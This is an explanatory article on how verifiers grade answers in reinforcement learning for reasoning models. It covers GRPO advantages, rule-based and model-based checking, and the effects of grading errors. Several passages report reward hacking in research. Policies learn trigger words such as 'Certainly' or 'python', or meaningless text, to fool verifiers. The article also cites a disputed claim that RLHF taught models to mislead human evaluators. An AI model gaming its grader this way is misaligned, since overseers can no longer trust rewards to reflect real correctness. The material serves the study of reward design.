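# Rewards that grade answers by meaning in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

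## What does a reward function compare when a model is trained to reason?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a program assigns that output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. For reasoning tasks such as mathematics problems, they usually store a reference answer for each training question and base the reward on whether the model's answer agrees with it. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In August 2026, *PaperGym*, a paper on training models to write research plans, described RLVR as the dominant way to train for reasoning after pretraining.

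A model's answer can agree with the reference answer in several senses. A program that compares written forms may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this example to show the limits of hand-written rules. Researchers have therefore tried rewards that compare meaning, and which answers such a reward grades correctly depends on exactly what it compares.

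### One step of training

The model being trained is called the policy. At each step, the policy receives a question and writes several complete responses, called rollouts, which it samples at random so that they differ. A verifier, which may be a short program or another language model, compares each rollout with the reference answer and outputs a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the policy slightly to make the higher-scoring rollouts more likely and the others less likely.

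*Tulu 3* shows that a reward may need to depend only on the final answer. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the verifier extracts the last number in the rollout and compares it with the stored answer. The reward is 10 if they match and 0 if they do not, regardless of the working that leads to the number.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied the same idea on a larger scale. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The reward was the equally weighted sum of a rule-based check of correctness and a check that the reasoning appeared between prescribed tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A rollout could run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, but on a mathematics problem the accuracy reward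 depended only on the final answer.

The update also needs a standard for what counts as a good score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the one that many later experiments adopted, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the rollouts for the same question. The advantage *A* of rollout *i* is its reward *r* minus the group's mean reward μ, divided by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

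$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose four rollouts have rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. Every token of a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so the update pushes up the probability of the whole text of the first and fourth rollouts and pushes down that of the second and third. Some software divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation, which gives 0.58 and advantages of about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, lists this convention, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the things that affect the estimate.

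Since the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, the advantages depend only on the relative differences between rewards in the group. A reward of 10 for a correct answer, as in *Tulu 3*, would give the same advantages as a reward of 1. Rewards of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 would also give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A similarity score that barely separates good answers from bad can therefore change the policy as much as a clear verdict of correct or incorrect, and if those small differences reflect wording, the policy learns to produce the wording that scores higher. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division and so doesn't magnify small differences.

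When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that step. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which normalizes rewards in a similar way, interprets such cases as questions too hard or too easy for the current policy. A verifier that wrongly rejects every correct rollout has the same effect. But when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation shrinks, which enlarges the advantages, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If one rollout in sixteen passes, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 1 when half of them pass. A single mistaken pass on a hard question therefore gets almost four times the weight of a pass on a question of medium difficulty.

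### How a verifier can be wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. False positives lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and false negatives lower recall, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts.

Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of three widely used rule-based verifiers, which are programs that compare numbers and formulas using hand-written rules. On mathematics answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model of early 2025, all three had a precision above 99%, so a response that passes is almost certainly correct. Their average recall was only 86%, meaning they rejected 14% of the correct responses, so a fail is much weaker evidence that a response is wrong.

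During training, precision depends on the policy as well as on the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the policy gets 100 of 200 answers right, the verifier passes 95 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, for a precision of 83%. If the policy gets only 20 of 200 right, the same verifier passes 19 correct answers and 36 wrong ones, so precision falls to 35% and most of the reward goes to wrong answers. Precision measured on one model's answers is therefore a poor guide to the verifier's precision on a much weaker model, or on the same model a thousand steps later.

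High recall does not make up for low precision. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Qwen3 8B learned short programming tasks from a language model's verdicts, while software tests provided a trusted check. A judge with 4 billion parameters had slightly higher recall than one with 30 billion but lower precision and accuracy, and its high recall did not ensure useful rewards. According to the paper, this comparison cannot separate the harm done by false positives from the harm done by false negatives. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas false positives that the model being trained can learn to trigger may halt or reverse it.

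All of these quantities depend on what the designer counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi observe that a right final answer reached through faulty steps is a true positive if the designer cares about the answer and a false positive if the designer cares about the reasoning. The reference answer can also be wrong or incomplete, and then even a verifier that applies it faithfully rewards the wrong thing.

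### Correctness and preference

A reward can also come from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. That model then scores new responses. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes a preference-style reward as R(q, r), a function of the question and the response, and a reference-based reward as R(q, gt, r), where gt is the ground truth, or reference answer. Researchers usually test a preference model by whether it ranks the better of two responses higher, and a verifier by whether it labels a single response correctly.

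Most language models judge correctness more accurately when they can see the reference answer. Yan and colleagues had language models judge 2,000 responses, half of them correct, first with the reference answer and then without it. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9% for Qwen3-32B and from 83.3% to 75.0% for Llama-3.3-70B. Only the smallest model in the comparison lost no accuracy, and it did worse than guessing in both conditions. The same study tested ready-made reward models on the easier task of picking the correct response out of a pair, where guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 78%. One that scored 93% on RewardBench, a standard test of agreement with preferences, scored 63% on this task.

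People can prefer answers for reasons other than correctness. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on chatbots with web search, found that users favored responses with more citations, and that irrelevant citations were nearly as strongly associated with their votes as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). By contrast, *SciArena* (2025) found that users judging answers to questions about scientific literature rewarded supporting citations and marked down irrelevant ones. The gap between preference and correctness seems to vary with the raters and the task.

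Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards: the one we really want (for instance, whether the answer is correct), the approval of a human with limited time, and the automatic proxy for that approval used in training. Their main result, that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators, is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of it to major bugs and found no support for the original claims in the one experiment they corrected. The distinction between the three rewards does not depend on that result.

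Developers often use both kinds of reward but keep them apart. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 with rule-based rewards on reasoning questions and preference-based reward models on general requests. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without any improvement at the intended task. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks rollouts first by verified correctness and then by preference. In *Tulu 3*, adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave worse results than using the verifiable reward alone.

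A reward can still measure correctness rather than preference when a language model does the grading. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three cases. Rules check the answer whenever they can. If the expected answer is free-form text, a model decides whether the response matches it. If there is no definite answer, as in creative writing, a model gives feedback based only on the question and response. Rewards that compare meaning belong mainly to the free-form case, where the grader has to interpret language but has a reference answer to compare the response with.

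### A balloon and four answers

For short mathematical answers, the choice of comparison may matter little. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with five rewards, ranging from a character-by-character match to grading by a 72-billion-parameter model, and graded every trained model with all five. Under each scorer, the share of problems with at least one accepted answer in 32 attempts rose by 28 to 33 percentage points. For any one trained model, the five estimates of this gain differed by at most 1.1 points.

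Most questions that people ask do not have short answers that rules can check. Su and colleagues found that reference answers average 1 word in GSM8K and 1.3 words in MATH, a set of competition problems, but between 34 and 54 words in school mathematics questions collected from educational websites. In their sample of real exam questions, 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that rules could check, compared with 45.4% of questions across a wider range of subjects.

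Consider, then, the question of why a helium balloon rises. The reference answer is "Because helium is less dense than air, the upward buoyant force is greater than the balloon's weight." A policy produces four rollouts:

- **A:** "The air it displaces weighs more than the balloon, so the net force is upward." This is a correct paraphrase.
- **B:** "Because helium is more dense than air, the upward buoyant force is greater than the balloon's weight." One word differs from the reference, and the answer is wrong.
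- **C:** "Helium is lighter." This is true as far as it goes, but it leaves out the forces.
- **D:** "Let us think about this question carefully." The sentence has no content.

A good verifier should accept A, which shares few words with the reference, and reject B, which shares nearly all of them. How it should grade C depends on whether the designer wants to give partial credit. Under the GRPO formula, each way of grading the four answers trains the policy differently.

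| How the verifier grades | Rewards for A, B, C, D | Advantages for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only an exact copy of the reference | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Accepts A alone | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Accepts A and gives C half credit | 1, 0, 0.5, 0 | +1.51, −0.90, +0.30, −0.90 |
| Accepts A, and D by mistake | 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |

Exact matching gives the policy no learning signal here, although one of the four answers is right. Half credit for C changes the incomplete answer's advantage from negative to slightly positive, but only because the other rollouts are poor. If B had been a second correct paraphrase, the rewards would have been 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and C's advantage would have been −0.30. In the last row, the empty sentence is reinforced as much as the correct explanation, even though it would fit any other question equally well.

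The reward designs researchers have tried differ in what they use from these four texts. String matching and overlap scores compare characters and words, while embedding similarity compares vectors that a neural network assigns to the texts. Entailment scores test whether one statement follows from another, and a language model acting as judge takes the whole text as input.

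## What is lost when answers are graded by their written form?

A rule-based verifier turns a response into a reward in three steps, and a correct answer can fail at any of them. The verifier extracts the final answer, normalizes it and the reference answer by removing differences that should not matter, and compares the results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes current systems for mathematics as combinations of answer extraction, exact matching, symbolic simplification and rewards for correct formatting.

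### From response to reward

Developers usually ask the policy to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX. The verifier finds the box by searching for a fixed text pattern. If there is no box, it may reject the response or fall back on a cruder rule, such as taking the last number. In the sentence "She has 12 apples left, enough for 3 pies", that rule extracts 3 when the answer is 12. Long responses make extraction harder. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *xVerify* that reasoning models write intermediate results and sometimes overturn their first answer, so a pattern can easily match the wrong candidate. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

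Normalization deletes spaces, dollar signs and prefixes such as "x =", and replaces variants of a command with a single form. It can leave trivial differences in place, such as "N=n" against "n", which *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists among the pairs that rule-based verifiers fail to match. It can also delete information that matters. If the reference answer is "3 hours" and the normalizer deletes units, the grader rejects "180 minutes" and accepts "3 minutes".

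The simplest comparison is an exact match between the two normalized strings, which rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. A numeric comparison converts both to numbers and allows for rounding. With a relative tolerance ε, it accepts an answer *a* for a reference *b* if

$$|a - b| \le \varepsilon\,|b|$$

With a relative tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the verifier accepts 85.71 for 600/7, as most teachers would. But the permitted gap grows with the reference answer and reaches 1 at 10,000. The verifier then accepts 10,001 for 10,000, which is wrong if the question asks how many ways there are to arrange some objects. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested a verifier with this tolerance on answers that were off by one. The verifier rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upward.

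Symbolic comparison uses algebra software, most often the Python library SymPy, to test whether two expressions are equal, for instance by checking that their difference simplifies to zero. It accepts 2√2 for √8, which a string comparison would reject. According to the blog post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), this step raises the reported accuracy of the base version of Qwen3-8B on 500 MATH problems by about 18 percentage points, with no change to the model.

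But the software must first parse both answers. Chen and colleagues note that rules can have trouble matching even "one hundred" with "100". *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures on longer formulas. SymPy did not recognize −4*n*i and −4i*n* as equal, because the symbols were in a different order and one answer set the imaginary unit i in a different font. In another failed match, the response used *m* as the index of an infinite product where the reference used *n*, and the reference began with the words "The generating function is". The answers to the balloon question are sentences with nothing to parse, so a rule can only compare them as strings.

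### How often rules reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues measured these losses on 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets that developers use for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o labeled each response as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the recall of three rule-based verifiers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to questions from these four datasets and a fifth dataset of general science questions.

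| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The paper highlights an average recall of 86%, but that figure is for the Verl verifier alone, which mostly compares strings. The other two verifiers parse LaTeX and average 92% and 93% on the mathematics datasets. All three do worse on Skywork-OR1, the most challenging of the four datasets. On general science, which includes physics and finance, each rejects more than 40% of the correct answers. Precision stays between 98% and 100% throughout.

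Recall also falls as the answering model gets stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on the two DeepSeek-R1 models in the study and was higher on the two weaker Qwen2.5 models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. If the same holds within a training run, a verifier will reject a growing share of correct answers as the policy starts to solve harder problems.

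Xin took a different approach that needs no labels, rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore an error. Math-Verify accepted 53.8% of the rewrites when set to read plain expressions and 79.9% in its default LaTeX setting. A checker that compares answers first as strings, then as numbers, then with SymPy accepted 87.3%, and a string normalizer from the DeepSeekMath project accepted 95.2%.

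The string normalizer scored high partly because Xin counted only the kinds of rewrite that each configuration is designed to handle, so the normalizer lost no points for rejecting every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set. Over all 31,266 rewrites, the published counts imply an acceptance rate of about 87% for both the normalizer and the cascade, and about 42% for Math-Verify on plain expressions.

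Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the errors in Math-Verify's default setting, which accepted 1/2 but rejected the same fraction followed by a period. The cascade correctly graded every rewrite it could parse, but it failed to parse 12.7% of them. In training, these unparsed answers still need a reward, and a reward of zero has the same effect as a rejection.

The audit is more useful for finding faults than for predicting how often a policy will run into them in training. Math-Verify accepted 93% of the correct mathematics answers that a real model wrote, compared with 80% of the artificial rewrites, presumably because real answers contain fewer stray periods.

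### What the rejections cost

Xu and colleagues checked how often Prime Verifier, a common rule-based verifier, rejects correct answers. They used it to grade DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to questions from Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of over 250,000 mathematics problems. Two language models then re-examined 226,000 rejected responses, and both marked 38.5% of them as correct. A manual check of 200 of these judgments found one mistake.

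This figure is a share of the rejections, not of all responses, so the verifier's recall can still be fairly high. If a policy answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the verifier has a recall of 93%, the verifier rejects 63 correct answers along with the 100 wrong ones, and 39% of its rejections are errors. At the same recall, that percentage rises as the policy gets more accurate.

The most common cause was natural language in either the response or the reference answer, such as "odd" versus "any odd number of participants". The next most common was a difference in formatting or notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

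During training, these errors kept the policy from learning from some questions it had answered correctly. In GRPO runs on 5,000 difficult questions with eight rollouts each, Prime Verifier marked all eight rollouts wrong for about half of the questions in the early stages. When language models regraded the rollouts, that share fell to 35%. The policy had therefore solved about 15% of the questions at least once without learning from them.

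As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose TinyV, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the answers Prime Verifier rejects. Given the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, it outputs "True" or "False" without writing out any reasoning. It added 6% overhead to training. Because TinyV doesn't check accepted answers, it cannot remove false positives, though it can add new ones. Huang and colleagues tested a similar two-stage verifier.

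With TinyV, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For the first model, nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the same researchers chose because rules grade them badly. Accuracy there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while accuracy on the other three benchmarks changed by about one point in either direction. Prime Verifier was also known to wrongly reject correct answers to the training questions. The experiment is therefore evidence that correcting false negatives helps on the kind of question that produces them, but it shows little sign of a broader improvement in mathematics.

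### How policies and questions come to fit the rule

A policy can also avoid rejection by changing how it writes. Suppose four rollouts are all correct, two giving 1/2 and two giving 0.5, and the verifier accepts only 1/2. The update makes the policy more likely to write fractions but contains no information about mathematics.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of adaptation in isolation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier that had the right results but rejected correct answers containing a common LaTeX marker for displayed formulas. The models first stopped using the marker, then improved at arithmetic and reached a similar level to models trained with an error-free verifier. In a more extreme version, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to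 answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language-detection software misidentify the language. Both improved at the task after a longer delay.

Ordinary training shows milder forms of this. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learn to add `\boxed{}` because Math-Verify checks for it. Part of the early rise in reward during training can therefore come from formatting. The effect may be large for base models, which have not been trained to follow answer formats. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, changing the scorer changed the reported accuracy of Qwen3 base models by up to about 80 points.

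Adapting to the grader may also affect how a model reasons. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a report on an open mathematics model, suggests that penalizing correct answers pushes a policy toward needlessly complicated reasoning. Its developers improved the Math-Verify verifier, and their model's accepted responses were shorter than those of a comparable model, Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview. The two models differ in more than their verifiers, so the comparison is weak evidence for that explanation.

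The policy can adapt only if it discovers a form that the verifier accepts. It can easily learn by trial and error to box its answer or write it as a fraction, and the same habit is then rewarded on thousands of questions. When the reference answer is a full sentence, there is no such habit to learn. The policy would have to guess the exact words someone chose for that one question, and every reward in the group is zero until a rollout happens to match them.

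Developers can instead choose questions whose answers a rule can check easily, but the model then loses what it could have learned from the excluded questions. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions with easily checked answers from DeepScaleR, and it scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math. It scored 58.6% when trained on their harder-to-check questions with the same rule-based verifier, even though the verifier rejected many correct answers. The two sets of questions may differ in other ways, such as difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of answer format.

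Multiple choice makes grading trivial, but it changes the task. Aggarwal and colleagues took graduate-level multiple-choice questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, all with answers such as equations or sets, and removed the options. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 62.9% for OpenAI's o3 and from 69.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-235B. Some decline is expected because producing an answer is harder than choosing one. But the researchers also show Qwen3-235B working backward from the options to find the one that fits, which it can't do without them.

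### What rules do well

Rules remain attractive because they cost almost nothing to run. Xin produced more than 300,000 verdicts on ordinary processors, with a five-second limit on each. Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 in 2025 to have GPT-4o grade a test set of about 6,100 responses. At that price per response, grading the roughly 5.3 million rollouts from the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run would cost about $11,000, and more if the responses were longer.

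A rule also gives the same verdict on the same pair of answers every time, as long as the software and its settings stay the same. Developers can trace a false rejection to a particular line of code and fix it permanently, which is easy for a fault like the trailing period. Language models are less consistent. When Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to group equivalent answers, it sometimes judged A equal to B and B equal to C, but A different from C, a contradiction that exact matching of normalized strings cannot produce.

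The most important advantage of rule-based grading for training is its low rate of false positives. A policy gains nothing from confident phrasing or filler if the verifier checks only a boxed number, whereas Huang and colleagues saw policies learn to fool some model-based verifiers with meaningless text. But the evidence that rules have near-perfect precision comes mostly from short answers. For more complex answers, Aggarwal and colleagues collected 200 cases in which the rule-based Math-Verify and the model o3 disagreed, half accepted by Math-Verify and half by o3. Human annotators agreed with each other on 168 cases and sided with o3 in 94% of those. The published counts imply that at least 83 of the 168 were wrong answers that Math-Verify had accepted. The sample included only disagreements, so it gives no overall error rate, but it shows that a pass from a rule is less reliable for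 a matrix or a piecewise function than for a single number.

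## How much does an occasional grading error matter for learning?

A training run uses grades for thousands or millions of rollouts, so the effects of occasional errors can partly cancel out. For the simplest kind of error, we can calculate how much of the useful signal remains.

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a correct one with probability *b*, whatever the question and the wording. Let the true reward *r*\* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer then receives 1 − *b* on average, and a wrong answer receives *a*. One formula covers both cases:

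$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. The term *a* is the same for every rollout, so the subtraction removes it. What remains is the signal from an error-free verifier, multiplied by

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. It is 1 for an error-free verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

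Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, so its *J* is 0.90. A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, so its *J* is 0.50.

In Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation σ, grading errors reduce the signal by exactly this factor. Standard GRPO divides by σ, which grading errors also change. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that the average advantage of a correct answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by *J*/σ, where σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)) and *q* is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. The table applies this formula to the two verifiers, assuming large groups.

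| Share of rollouts that are correct | Gap with no errors | Gap with the rule (*J* = 0.90) | Gap with the language model (*J* = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.27 | 1.23 |

On questions of medium difficulty, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to *J*. On hard questions, grading with the language model preserves only 31% of the gap. Nearly all rewards in such a group should be zero, but false positives increase σ, which shrinks every advantage. False negatives have the same effect on easy questions, where grading with the rule preserves 68% of the gap. Because σ is never negative, dividing by it cannot change the direction of learning, which depends only on the sign of *J*.

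### Errors with and without a pattern

The calculation assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Egashira and colleagues call such errors random, and call errors systematic if they depend on the question or on some other property of the response. Gupta and Joshi further distinguish the systematic errors that a policy can exploit, which are those it can trigger often enough for training to reinforce the behavior that triggers them.

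In the balloon example, if a verifier accepts any response beginning with "Let us think", the policy can trigger that error on every question. A mistake in the stored answer about balloons is also systematic, but the policy can't exploit it on other questions.

A policy does not always learn to exploit the errors that incomplete software tests produce. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the share of false positives did not grow during training in any of three model families, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

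If the policy can exploit a grading error, *a* and *b* are no longer constant. The policy produces the text that triggers the error more often, so *a* rises and a *J* measured before training soon becomes out of date. Once every rollout contains the trigger, the verifier accepts everything, all advantages are zero and learning stops.

### A test with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues tested this distinction by planting errors in a verifier for the decimal arithmetic task described earlier. Each question had three to six numbers to add or subtract. Training lasted 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four rollouts per question. Software can compute the correct answers, so the researchers could track the true reward alongside the faulty one. The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 new questions.

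| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right result | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

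Qwen lost less than four points from random errors at these high rates, though OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The planted patterns did more harm. With the 10% tolerance, by about step 50 nearly every rollout passed, and improvement stalled.

The two trigger words had different effects because they belong to different ways of answering. Policies that learned to write "Certainly" mostly still reasoned correctly afterwards, but gained little reward by improving. Those that learned to write "python" produced imitation code followed by a made-up output, and so unlearned the arithmetic.

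To measure this difference, the researchers defined the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*. It is the average advantage, computed from the true reward, of the set *S* of responses that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

A positive conditional advantage means that responses with the trigger are more often correct than the rest of their group. The researchers then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The policy trained with it ended up repeating its instructions and got 2% of the answers right. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. It became rarer during training, and the policy reached 89% accuracy. With "To the result", a common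 phrase with a conditional advantage of 0.27, accuracy plateaued at 68%.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. When the researchers halved the tolerance band by keeping only the part on one side of the correct answer, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first. But training went worse, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

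Using the error-free verifier at one step in ten largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. When "python" triggered the grading error only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

The qualitative pattern also held for OLMo3-32B, but one arithmetic task with artificial triggers cannot show how often real verifiers have errors of this kind. Language models used as judges do have some of these errors, and policies have found them.

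### Tolerance to random flips

*J* makes a sharp prediction for purely random errors. Rad and colleagues treat a policy as choosing among a few recurring ways to solve a problem, some correct and some not. In the simplest version, with one of each, the probability *p* of a wrong answer changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If *J* is positive, *p* falls toward zero however noisy the verifier is, and noise affects only how long this takes. If *J* is negative, *p* rises toward 1. At *J* = 0 there is no systematic change.

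The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some verdicts of the software tests. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
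| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at *J* = 0 is clear, but the claim that noise affects only the speed of learning remains untested here, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended. That claim also depends on the algorithm. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and in the same theory, training with this penalty settles at an error rate that depends on *J*.

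False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same *J* of 0.3, and the division by σ may help to explain why. On a question that the policy answers correctly 12.8% of the time, the formula gives a gap of 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Late in training, when most answers are correct, the gap is larger with only false positives.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that training in mathematics can tolerate many grading errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with proximal policy optimization and reversed the rewards of all four rollouts for a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed (*J* = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. With 50% reversed (*J* = 0), training failed. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant. Gupta and Joshi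 note that it collapsed with 30% reversed, although *J* was still 0.4.

The 72% is less impressive given another run in the same study, in which Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", without checking the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.2% before the responses grew too long and performance declined. Most of the gain from 5% therefore required no information about correctness, and the experiment leaves less than six points for a better verifier to add.

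*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports similar tolerance on short programming tasks. When up to 20% of groups had all their test results reversed, Qwen3 8B scored within one percentage point of its noise-free result of 89.0%. At 30%, it scored about two points below the noise-free result. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, because the study used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

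Reversing every grade in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*)*A*, or 60% of its normal size at 20% noise. Lv and colleagues expected reversing individual rollouts' grades to matter less, but the programming experiments suggest the opposite. At 10% noise, Qwen3 8B's best score was 89.1% with whole-group reversals and 86.4% with individual ones, though the 86.4% averages only two runs. Individual reversals also widen the spread of rewards in groups that should be nearly unanimous. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, 10% noise reduces the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong answers to 62% of its normal size with individual reversals, compared with 80% for whole-group reversals.

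A real judge's errors did much more harm. In the single run with the 4-billion-parameter judge described earlier, the policy's score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising.

### Wrong reference answers

The results on random flips seem to support using imperfect graders that take little compute. Zhu and Kang (2026) reach a much less encouraging conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, but they studied a different kind of error, where a working verifier checks answers against a wrong reference answer.

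Zhu and Kang started with a dataset of supposedly wrong reference answers, which another research group had collected from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Using GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual checks, they found that 16.4% of these answers were correct. They removed the correct ones and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct references, about the same as when the reward checked only for a boxed answer. When they mixed wrong references with correct ones, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong to 9.8 points with 100% wrong.

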